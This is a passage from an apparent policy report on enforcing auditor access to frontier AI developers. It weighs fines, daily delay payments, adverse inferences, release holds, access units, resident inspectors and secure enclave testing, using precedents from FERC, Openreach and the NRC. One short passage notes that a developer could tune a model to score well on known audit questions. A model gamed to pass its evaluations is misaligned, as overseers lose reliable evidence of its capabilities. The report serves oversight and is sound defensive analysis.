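| FRONTIER Act, sections 4 and 5 (bill) | $1 million per violation, with each day a separate violation | US attorney general and participating state attorneys general, in court | $4 million |
| EU AI Act | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | $60 million, if the developer's turnover was $10 billion |

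Only the maximum European fine is high enough to deter this developer. Actual fines are often far below the maximum, so the expected cost is probably lower.

The Illinois penalties that Levi and colleagues list are small relative to the revenue of the companies they cover. In May 2026 Anthropic put its revenue run rate, which scales up revenue from a recent short period, often a month, to a full year, at over $47 billion. A run rate isn't a forecast, and for a fast-growing company it can be several times the previous year's revenue. At $47 billion a year, Anthropic would take in about $5.4 million an hour, so a $3 million penalty would equal roughly half an hour of revenue.

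The Illinois Act also expressly rules out private lawsuits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. An auditor that can't get the records therefore depends on the attorney general to take up its case, which also lowers p.

The federal bill's daily penalty is better suited to deterring delay because it grows with the wait. But $1 million is less than 1% of a day's revenue at Anthropic's run rate. The bill also never defines "timely", so a court would have to decide on which day a slow response became a violation and the penalty began.

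Section 5 of the U.S. House of Representatives bill has a further gap. Its list of subsections whose breach leads to a fine includes the duty to give an IVO access but omits subsection (l), on keeping records, and subsection (n), on giving the government the unredacted report and supporting materials. The attorney general could still ask a court to order compliance, but an order can't restore deleted files. So a developer could face a smaller penalty for destroying an assessment's supporting records than for refusing to show them. This may be a drafting slip, since the list includes subsection (k), which comes just before (l) and places no duty on developers.

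### The European rules

The EU's penalty is larger, but it applies to requests from the Commission, not those from a private auditor. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer that fails to provide access to a model for an evaluation, or that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million.

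The Commission has to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Negligence is much easier to prove than a plan to obstruct, and it would cover a company that was careless about which records it handed over. The maximum fine depends on the previous year's turnover, which helps companies that are growing quickly. A developer with annualized revenue of $47 billion and turnover of $10 billion the year before would face a fine of at most $300 million, a little over two days of its current revenue.

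*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, supplies much of the detail that the AI Act left open. When the Commission requests access to a model, its decision must specify the tools, conditions and time limit. The decision can also set minimum connection speeds and require as much access as the developer's own employees have. The developer must make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. If it needs more time, it must ask before the deadline and give reasons.

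These rules make noncompliance easier to prove, because an expert can compare what the developer delivered with a written list. A developer that promised "appropriate" access could argue about a rate limit for weeks, but if the Commission has ordered a stated number of requests per minute, the expert can check whether the developer supplies them.

The Commission generally has five years from the offence to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts the period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. This long period also raises p, since a former employee may describe missing records long after the audit has ended. But fines come slowly. The developer has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can challenge any fine in court. The Commission's penalty against Microsoft came more than two years after the original order, and an AI model might be obsolete after a similar delay.

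### Emergency powers need evidence

Both the EU rules and the federal bill allow faster action against a dangerous model. The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement. Under the bill, the US Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that defied the order could pay up to $10 million a day. Broadband Breakfast reports that another House bill, Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, would set the daily maximum at $20 million.

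Obstruction can weaken these powers because the official has to point to a danger, and the withheld records may be the best evidence of it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could demand a hearing on a suspension, where the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. A developer's refusal to share its test results is a good reason to worry about a model, but it may not be enough to prove that catastrophe is imminent.

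Fathom (2026), which supports the bill, wants the government to have more tools to make companies fix gaps in their safety measures before a catastrophe is imminent. The power to act when evidence is missing would be one such tool.

### China and the American audit inspectors

A sanction triggered solely by a lack of access worked in a dispute between the United States and China. A 2002 US law created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, including firms based abroad. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities refused full inspections in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing state secrets and national sovereignty, while Chinese companies continued to raise money in New York.

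In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that employees had fabricated about $300 million of sales. That December, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The act barred a company's shares from trading in the United States if a foreign government's position prevented the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board from fully inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. American authorities did not have to prove that the auditor had done anything wrong or that China's secrecy argument was insincere.

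In December 2021, the board formally found that China was blocking its inspections, which put more than 100 companies at risk. In August 2022, the two sides agreed that the board could choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete, unredacted working papers, and interview staff. More than 30 of its inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong. On December 15, 2022, the board announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time.

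The access allowed the board to find serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it examined, as it reported in May 2023. In each of the seven, the audit firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. By then Congress had shortened the three years to two, which kept up the pressure. The board continued its inspections, and as of early 2025 it had not made a new finding that China was blocking them.

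The threat of delisting was probably not the only reason China agreed. Its economy was weak in 2022, and it wanted to keep foreign investors. The agreement took 20 months to reach, far too long for an AI audit before a launch. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited the cost of staying listed, but leaving also meant that inspectors could not review their future audits. If a law applied only to released models, an AI developer could similarly avoid an audit by keeping a model for internal use.

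Even so, the case is good evidence that what triggers a sanction can matter as much as how large it is. The trigger here was that the inspectors had not seen the papers, which China could hardly deny, whereas it could have contested an accusation of bad faith for years.

### Comparing the remedies

Fines raise the cost of obstruction only after somebody has proved it. Three other remedies work earlier.

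**Automatic payments for delay.** The developer pays a fixed amount for each day it is late, as in the New York telephone settlement, whatever the reason. Proving the delay requires only the dates of the request and the delivery, so p is close to 1. In the earlier example, a developer 14 days late at $1 million a day would pay $14 million, twice what it hoped to save. The payments should go to a public fund, because an auditor that received them would have a reason to make requests the developer could not meet. The payments are less useful against bad records that arrive on time, and a rich developer may decide that the delay is worth the price.

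**Fast arbitration.** The neutral expert who rules on security restrictions could settle every dispute over access. British construction law offers a precedent. Payment disputes used to last so long that small contractors could go bankrupt while waiting, so a 1996 Act let either side take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally decides within 28 days. Both sides must follow the decision at once, even if a court later reverses it. An AI auditor would need a much faster ruling. Arbitration suits honest disagreements about what is necessary or safe to disclose, but it needs a penalty in case the loser ignores the ruling. Some disclosures can't be undone, so the expert should start with supervised access rather than order the developer to hand over copies.

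A regulator could count missing evidence against the developer. International rules on dumping (selling exports at unfairly low prices) already allow something similar. If an exporter withholds necessary information, the investigating country can decide the case on the facts available, and the exporter may get a worse result than if it had cooperated. The EU's AI rules contain two smaller examples. The Commission may treat a document as not confidential if the company doesn't justify its confidentiality claim, and a file that can't be opened counts as never received.

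Suppose a developer says its model is below the threshold for dangerous biological capabilities but won't provide the test logs. The auditor would treat the model as above the threshold, and the developer would have to apply the stricter safeguards it had promised for such models. The developer would then gain very little by obstructing the audit. In the formula, this remedy lowers B, while fines raise F.

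The assumption made about missing records has to be about as bad as the worst result the developer might be hiding. Otherwise the developer still gains by hiding it. This can be unfair to a developer that accidentally lost its records, so that developer should be able to rerun the test in front of the auditor, which would often settle the question better than the original logs.

These remedies work best together. A law could send disagreements to arbitration, charge the developer for each day of delay after the ruling, and apply the adverse assumption if the evidence never arrives. Fines would remain for lying and destroying records, which are serious enough to justify the time it takes to prove them.

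### Holding up the release

The strictest version of the last remedy is to bar the developer from releasing the model until the evidence arrives. The regulator then doesn't have to estimate what the launch is worth, because a hold automatically costs the developer more when the launch is more valuable. A fine of $35 million, by contrast, may be far too low. A developer that obstructed an audit to avoid a delay would also be delaying its own release.

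Developers can reasonably object that auditors have too much power if they can hold a model's release. A slow, careless or hostile auditor could block a product that thousands of customers depend on. It could keep adding requests until the developer agreed to a higher fee or a conclusion the auditor liked. A foreign competitor might release its model in the meantime. A hold can even reduce safety if the new model fixes weaknesses in the one customers are using.

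Much depends on how the law defines the hold. The regulator would impose it only if the developer had failed to provide an item on a list that both sides had before testing began. The auditor should not be able to impose a hold because it considers the model dangerous or wants another experiment. The developer could end the hold by supplying the item, or ask the neutral expert to rule that the item was unnecessary. An urgent security fix for an existing model should be exempt.

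A time limit would protect developers from slow reviewers. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a House bill, introduced on November 10, 2026, that would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a powerful model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. A developer could exploit that rule by delaying its records until the review period expired, so the period should pause while any item is overdue, as should the count of an evaluator's testing days.

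A hold could include other safeguards from the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders. An order must state what the developer has to do to end it. A first, provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, and a developer that requests a hearing gets a decision within 30 days. The government can also restrict only some uses of a model. If the missing logs concern cyberattacks, for example, a regulator could let the developer release the model to the public with its hacking abilities blocked, and hold back only the version for security professionals.

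These limits address most of the objection about power, but not the one about foreign competitors. A hold causes delay, and a country that adopts one alone accepts some risk that others will move faster. However, the developer mostly controls how long the delay lasts, because a developer that has kept its test logs in order can hand them over in an afternoon.

The House bill already includes a rule that Congress could turn into a hold. It would bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, a form listing its owners, addresses and contacts. Congress could make the statement valid only if the developer had given its auditor everything due so far. Congress would also have to raise the penalty of $10,000 a day, which is about seven seconds of revenue at Anthropic's run rate.

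That provision covers developing and operating a model as well as deploying it, so it would apply to models used only inside the company. A hold on public releases alone would not have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Switching off a model that staff already rely on is more disruptive than postponing a launch, so a regulator might begin by barring the developer from giving the model new permissions or more computing power until the missing records arrive.

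## Moving control of the process away from the developer

Even with a large penalty for obstruction, the developer's staff still run the queue, supply the tools and extract the logs. Electricity and telecoms regulators had the same problem with companies that owned networks their rivals needed, and eventually moved some of the control away from those companies. For AI, the options range from having an outsider watch the developer's process to having a regulator run the model on its own computers.

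| Arrangement | Who controls the queue | Who controls the tooling | Who controls the logs | Main cost | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside monitor | Developer | Developer | Developer, though the monitor can inspect them | A few staff | Readers trust a process that the monitor saw only in part |
| Separately managed access unit | The unit | The unit, with help from the developer's engineers | The unit extracts them | A permanent team inside the developer | Senior managers still influence the unit |
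| Permanent on-site inspectors | Inspectors for existing records, developer for anything new | Developer | Developer keeps them, but inspectors read them directly | Several inspectors per developer | Inspectors grow close to the developer |
| Neutral testing facility | The facility | The facility | The facility keeps test logs, the developer keeps its own | Computers, engineers and security | Thieves have another place to steal the model from |
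| Regulator that hosts the model | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator keeps test logs, the developer keeps its own | The same, with public staff | Theft, and use of the model for the government's own purposes |

More intrusive options give an auditor more of some kinds of access but not others. A regulator that hosts a model can test it at any time but still can't see how many times the developer ran a promised test or who approved the launch. Those records stay with the developer, so an on-site inspector would usually be more useful for checking compliance.

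An outside monitor is the easiest option to introduce because it changes nobody's job. It would compare how long auditors and the developer's own staff wait for access and check the reasons for refusals, but it would not audit the developer. Britain has a monitor of this kind for Openreach, BT's network business. According to Ofcom's *The Openreach Monitoring Unit*, the unit's checks include whether Openreach favours BT's own brands over other customers. A monitor is good at noticing repeated delays but would probably miss a single withheld file. It can only publish its findings unless the law also lets someone act on them.

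### Why separating the staff was not enough for electricity

In the early 1990s most large American power companies owned both power stations and the transmission lines that carried electricity to other areas. An independent producer could sell electricity to a distant town only if the owner of the lines, often a competitor, agreed to carry it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) found that line owners had discriminated against others who wanted to use their lines.

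In April 1996 FERC issued Order 888, which made the companies publish open terms for using their lines and follow the same terms for their own wholesale trades. Order 889, *Open Access Same-Time Information System and Standards of Conduct* (1996), which FERC issued the same month, made them post information about the lines, including spare capacity, on a shared electronic system. It also made them separate the staff who ran the lines from the staff who sold wholesale power, so that their own sellers would not learn about spare capacity first. Some commenters had wanted FERC to put the lines under independent operators. FERC chose the less intrusive remedy and said it would reconsider if that failed.

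The orders did open the market. By late 1999 almost all the companies had published their terms, and developers, nearly all independent, had proposed or started building about 30,000 megawatts of capacity in the northeastern United States and neighbouring parts of Canada. But customers still complained, and FERC's *Regional Transmission Organizations* (1999), or Order 2000, records many of their examples.

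In July 1999 the public utility in Clarksdale, Mississippi, tried to buy 20 megawatts from a neighbouring supplier. Entergy, which ran the lines, refused because it calculated that there was no spare capacity. Clarksdale complained, and the next day the posted spare capacity was 1,700 megawatts. By then the supplier had sold the power to someone else.

In another case, the power company AEP interrupted a delivery to an Indiana buyer for reliability reasons and told the buyer seven minutes later. That was too late to arrange a replacement at the market price of $35 per megawatt-hour, so the buyer paid AEP $100 for emergency power. The customers' group that reported this case objected that the company deciding when to interrupt deliveries also profited from the interruptions, though it did not insist that AEP had broken any rule.

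The power companies had a reasonable defence. Duke argued that anecdotes were not evidence of discrimination and that it had received few complaints. Entergy pointed out that the complainants were competitors, who stood to gain from making allegations. Others blamed honest mistakes in applying complicated new rules.

FERC mainly concluded that staff separation was hard for companies to implement and hard for outsiders to police. It had found serious problems with the separation at four or more companies, and its enforcement staff had verified other breaches, but it did not accuse the industry in general of bad faith. FERC accepted that it might be impossible to tell an honest error in posted capacity from a deliberate one. Formal complaints were expensive, and the chance to buy the power had usually gone before anyone could rule on them. Suspicion alone also did harm, because it made companies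 reluctant to share operating data with a line owner whose sales staff might see it.

An AI auditor is in much the same position as Clarksdale when the developer says its servers are full. The developer may launch the model before it finds spare capacity for the audit.

FERC's Order 2000 encouraged power companies to put their transmission lines under regional operators that were independent of anyone selling power. The companies could keep ownership of the lines. FERC did not force them to join, but most had to propose an operator by October 2000 or explain what was stopping them. FERC had already rejected the original plans for operators in New England and New York as not independent enough, because the power companies would have had too many votes on the committees advising the boards.

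Independent operators now run the grid for roughly two-thirds of US electricity demand, but much of the Southeast and West never joined one. It is unclear whether the operators' benefits justify their costs. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that experts disagreed about this and that FERC had not measured it.

FERC also kept refining its staff separation rules for companies that still ran their own lines. For some years, the rules had depended partly on which company in a corporate group employed a person. After losing a court case in 2006, FERC went back to rules based on what each employee does, partly to make them clearer and easier to enforce, as its *Standards of Conduct for Transmission Providers* (2008) explains. An AI law could use the same approach, because checking that the person who schedules auditors has no say in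 launch dates is easier than working out what a line on an organisation chart means in practice.

### Openreach before and after legal separation

BT owned most of Britain's local telephone network and also sold phone and broadband services over it. In 2005 it agreed to put the network in a separate division, Openreach, which started work in January 2006 and had to serve BT's rivals on equal terms. Under this arrangement, called functional separation, a unit has its own managers and rules but stays inside the company.

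Ten years later Ofcom concluded that the arrangement still left BT able to discriminate. BT's group managers made the big investment decisions for the network and could favour BT's own retail business. Openreach had also misused deadline extensions during this period. BT offered reforms in July 2016, and Ofcom's *Delivering a more independent Openreach* (2017) gives three reasons why they did not go far enough:

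- Openreach would remain a division, with no directors of its own who had legal duties to it.
- BT's chief executive and finance chief would stay closely involved in running it.
- Those two executives could see confidential information from BT's competitors when Openreach consulted them about its plans.

Ofcom thought that together these would let BT influence Openreach in ways that were "hard to identify". In November 2016 it said it would seek to impose legal separation, and in March 2017 BT agreed to make Openreach a separate company with a mostly independent board, though BT still owns it. Sky and other rivals had campaigned for a complete break-up, which Ofcom kept as a fallback if the new arrangement failed.

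The change took a year and a half. BT transferred 31,000 employees to the new company on October 1, 2018, according to an interim update in Ofcom's *Delivering a more independent Openreach* series. The government first had to adapt a guarantee that protected their pensions.

Computer Weekly's *BT and Openreach told to be more transparent over split* reported in 2019 that Ofcom saw real progress but wanted more strategic independence for Openreach and more openness about BT's oversight of it. Ofcom's running record, *Monitoring of compliance with the new governance arrangements relating to Openreach* (2017), reports that in September 2025 Ofcom said the commitments were working well, there had been few breaches and it had opened no new formal investigations. Advanced Television's *Ofcom* (2025) reported that full-fibre broadband had reached about three-quarters of UK homes by then.

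This is decent evidence that legal separation is workable, but weaker evidence that it caused the improvement. The count of breaches comes from monitoring offices within BT and Openreach, although Ofcom scrutinises what they report. Rival companies were also building fibre networks, and Ofcom had changed other rules to encourage investment, so nobody can say how much fibre Openreach would have built as a division of BT.

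### An access unit inside an AI developer

Neither history is a good reason to split an AI developer into two companies. A telephone network can sell its services to a retail business across a fairly clear boundary. But an AI developer's research, security and product teams hold the records an auditor needs, and a separate company would have to ask those teams for every record.

A separately managed unit within the developer is more realistic. It would issue the auditors' accounts, set their rate limits, search the logs and keep the dated list of requests. Ofcom's objections to BT's offer suggest how to protect such a unit. A committee of the board, not the chief executive, should appoint the head of the unit and set that person's pay. Executives responsible for a launch should have no power to direct the unit's work. The unit should also wait as long as it can before telling the teams under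 audit what an auditor has requested, so that nobody has time to alter the records.

Many large companies already have a similar unit, an internal audit department, which checks the company's own controls and reports directly to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, point out that such a department is designed to have unrestricted access to internal information. They also describe a mixed version, in which an employee leads the department and hires outside specialists. They acknowledge that in-house teams create less security risk than fully outsourced ones but raise more doubts about independence. An access unit would raise the same doubts, because its staff might hope for a job on the product team and might know without being told which requests the chief executive would prefer to delay.

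The largest developers could easily afford such a unit. Eight people who each cost the company $500,000 a year would cost $4 million in total, about 45 minutes of revenue at Anthropic's May 2026 run rate. Engineers who know the systems well enough to find the right logs are scarcer. If the unit has to borrow them from the research teams, the research managers can still slow it down.

### Inspectors who stay

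The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two at each site. They work for the government, but the NRC's rules require the operator to give them private office space at the plant. Once inspectors meet the security and safety requirements, the operator must also give them "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to what regular employees have. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

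An operator gains little by delaying a resident inspector for a week, because the inspector will still be there the week after. Inspectors can also notice things nobody would think to ask about, such as a meeting that suddenly moves or a team that stops filing reports.

Resident inspectors at an AI developer could have their own logins to the databases of training and test runs and attend the meetings where managers approve a launch. They would no longer have to wait for existing records, though they would still need the developer to supply computing time and any new tools. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have some of these advantages, but only by invitation.

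An inspector who spends years with the same people, and depends on them to explain how everything works, may start to see problems as they do. The NRC has normally limited a posting to seven years. It also bars inspectors from owning shares in the companies they inspect, and sends specialist teams from outside to carry out many inspections.

These precautions are not always enough. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid and left only a thin inner lining. The NRC's resident inspectors had worked at the plant for years with daily access but missed the problem, and a review by the agency found that it had failed to put together warning signs it already had. This doesn't prove that the inspectors were too friendly with the operator, since they could have been overworked or misjudged what they saw.

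Seven years would be too long for an inspector to stay at an AI developer, which could launch dozens of models in that time. Two or three years might be better, although a new inspector would need months to learn the company's systems. The developer could also offer an inspector a much higher salary than the government pays. A waiting period before inspectors can join a company they have inspected would help, but it would make the government job harder to fill.

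### How much control the Assurance Levels would move

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far a reader can rely on an audit. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain. The dates in the table are their predictions from January 2026.

| Level | Length | Main access | Estimated cost | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already feasible |
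| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, internal documents, samples of logs, interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access and authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus short-notice inspections and checks on the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

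Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's internal tests and draws its conclusions mainly from direct evidence, but still assumes the company isn't actively deceiving it. At both levels, the developer can keep running the queue and extracting the logs.

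The developer starts to lose control of the audit process at AAL-3, where someone else pays for the audit, the auditor can examine any area of concern, and an oversight body receives the unredacted report and can inspect the audit itself. At AAL-4, several independently selected teams audit at the same time, and the government probably has to take part. The highest levels would suit an agreement between rival countries, where each side might expect the other to cheat.

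The embedded assessments of late 2026 have some features of AAL-2, such as months of work, internal documents and staff interviews. But most cover a single subject, and an AAL-2 audit is supposed to look at the company's practices more broadly.

Control of the process can move away from the developer before AAL-3, although the levels rank audits mainly by depth. An outside monitor or a separate access unit would make an AAL-2 audit more reliable without giving anyone white-box access, and neither requires new technology.

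### Testing without handing over the weights

A developer that hosts the tests can see the auditor's questions. It could then train the model to answer them well, perhaps by accident if the questions end up in its training data. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure test environments in which the company can't watch or influence the tests. They compare these with those that regulators run for food, medical devices and car emissions.

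Government institutes already control part of the testing process. The UK's AI Security Institute writes its own tasks, builds simulated networks for models to attack, and publishes Inspect, its software for running tests. Hurel and colleagues report that it assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The institute controls the tasks and scoring, but a closed model usually stays on the developer's servers during testing, so the developer still decides when access starts, how many requests to allow and which version of the model responds.

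A secure enclave (a trusted execution environment used for testing) could give both sides more protection, because even the machine's owner should not be able to look inside it. A test would run roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, and the auditor encrypts the questions.
2. Each side checks, through attestation, that the enclave is running the program they agreed on, and only then sends its key.
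3. The enclave decrypts the weights and the questions and runs the test.
4. It releases the agreed results to the auditor and erases the rest.

In an enclave test, the auditor never sees the weights and the developer never sees the auditor's questions. OpenMined ran a small pilot with Anthropic and the institute, using its PySyft software on Nvidia H100 chips. Enclave testing of a full frontier model is still a proposal, as is a neutral facility that would hold such models for auditors.

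The enclave needs a limit on its output so that the auditor cannot smuggle out the weights disguised as results. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and the enclave releases at most 10 megabytes a day. Copying the weights out would take 100,000 days, or about 274 years. The limit would still allow several thousand answers a day of a few hundred words each, but it would be too low for transcripts of long agent tasks. At about four bytes per token, a transcript of five million tokens takes up 20 megabytes, or two days' allowance, so the auditor would have to analyse such transcripts inside the enclave.

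The limit doesn't protect everything, because a short description of how the developer designed the model would fit easily into a day's output and could be valuable to a rival. A developer may therefore insist on approving each program before the auditor runs it, which creates a new queue. The two sides could instead agree in advance on a list of permitted operations, such as asking questions, reading token probabilities and training a small detector on the activations. The auditor could combine these freely and would need approval only for operations not on the list.

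Using an enclave also leaves open who runs the computers. If the developer owns them, it can still say they are busy. A neutral facility would have its own machines, but it would need many of them. With a tenth of the capacity that OpenAI eventually gave METR's team, it would return the team to the rate it had on its first visit. Several developers or governments could share the cost, but they would probably all want the machines in the weeks before a launch.

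### The case for leaving control with the developer

The strongest objections concern security, expertise, speed and the government's own interests, and they apply much more to some arrangements than to others.

Security is a serious objection to any plan that puts the weights somewhere else, because each extra copy gives thieves another target. Access to the computers that run a model is also hard to supervise. Hurel and colleagues rate its risk of stolen credentials and of access lasting longer than it should as "high", and describe it as the hardest kind of access to detect and revoke. They were writing about private evaluators, but a regulator's staff would need the same kind of access.

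Governments sometimes fail to keep dangerous software secure. The US National Security Agency developed a tool called EternalBlue that exploited a flaw in Windows. Hackers obtained and published it in April 2017, and a month later the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. A stolen model could be harder to contain than EternalBlue, which Microsoft was able to counter by issuing a fix for Windows.

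In the summer of 2026, test environments failed both at outside evaluators and at OpenAI, so everyone who tests hacking agents should meet the same standard of isolation, no matter who runs the computers.

Developers also know their models best. A frontier model runs across many chips with specialised software, and an outside host that configures it badly may underestimate its capabilities. The host would have to ask the developer's engineers for help, which would return some control to the developer. It could limit this by recording what the engineers changed and checking afterwards that it can reproduce a few known results. Expertise is a good reason to let the developer build the tools, but it does little to justify letting the developer decide which auditor gets them first.

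Moving a model also takes time. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major model releases come roughly every 110 days. If a facility needed 30 days to install and check each model, more than a quarter of that interval would pass before testing began. An enclave at the developer's data centre would avoid most of the delay. Resident inspectors could also save time because they would already know the company when a new model arrived.

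The government's own interests may be the hardest problem. A government buys AI systems, its soldiers and spies want to use them, and it may want its own country's companies to beat foreign competitors. The National Security Agency used the Windows flaw for years before telling Microsoft, because the flaw was useful for spying. If an agency hosting a model finds that the model is good at breaking into foreign networks, the agency has a reason to keep that ability and say little about it. An official could also use control of the queue to delay a company that had annoyed the president.

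A safety institute's priorities can change without any scandal. Hurel and colleagues note that in 2025 the US government refocused its Center for AI Standards and Innovation on national security. The center's tasks now include looking for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems. This work is legitimate, but a developer that had agreed to let a safety institute host its model might have been less willing to do so under the new mandate.

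A law could reduce this risk by keeping intelligence agencies out of the hosting body and splitting the decryption key, so the model runs only if both the developer and the host take part. The developer could then block misuse, but it could also block a test, so a neutral expert would need the power to order it to supply its half of the key. A private host would avoid some of the political pressure. FERC's trouble with the voting rules in New England and New York suggests the developers should not control the host's board.

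Together, these objections make a good case against a regulator hosting frontier models now. They are much weaker against a monitor, an access unit or resident inspectors, because these don't require anyone to copy the weights. Inspectors could still leak secrets or serve the government's other interests, but developers already manage the same risk with thousands of employees and contractors.

FERC and Ofcom both tried separating the staff first and kept a stronger measure in reserve. FERC took less than four years to decide that separation was not enough, and Ofcom took about ten. An AI law could avoid a similar delay by stating in advance what would trigger the next step. For example, a developer might keep control of its process, under an outside monitor, until it misses three deadlines in a year or an auditor's random sample shows that more than 5% of test runs are missing from its logs.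 It would then have to set up an access unit whose head the regulator approves. If the same thing happened again within two years, the regulator would send resident inspectors.
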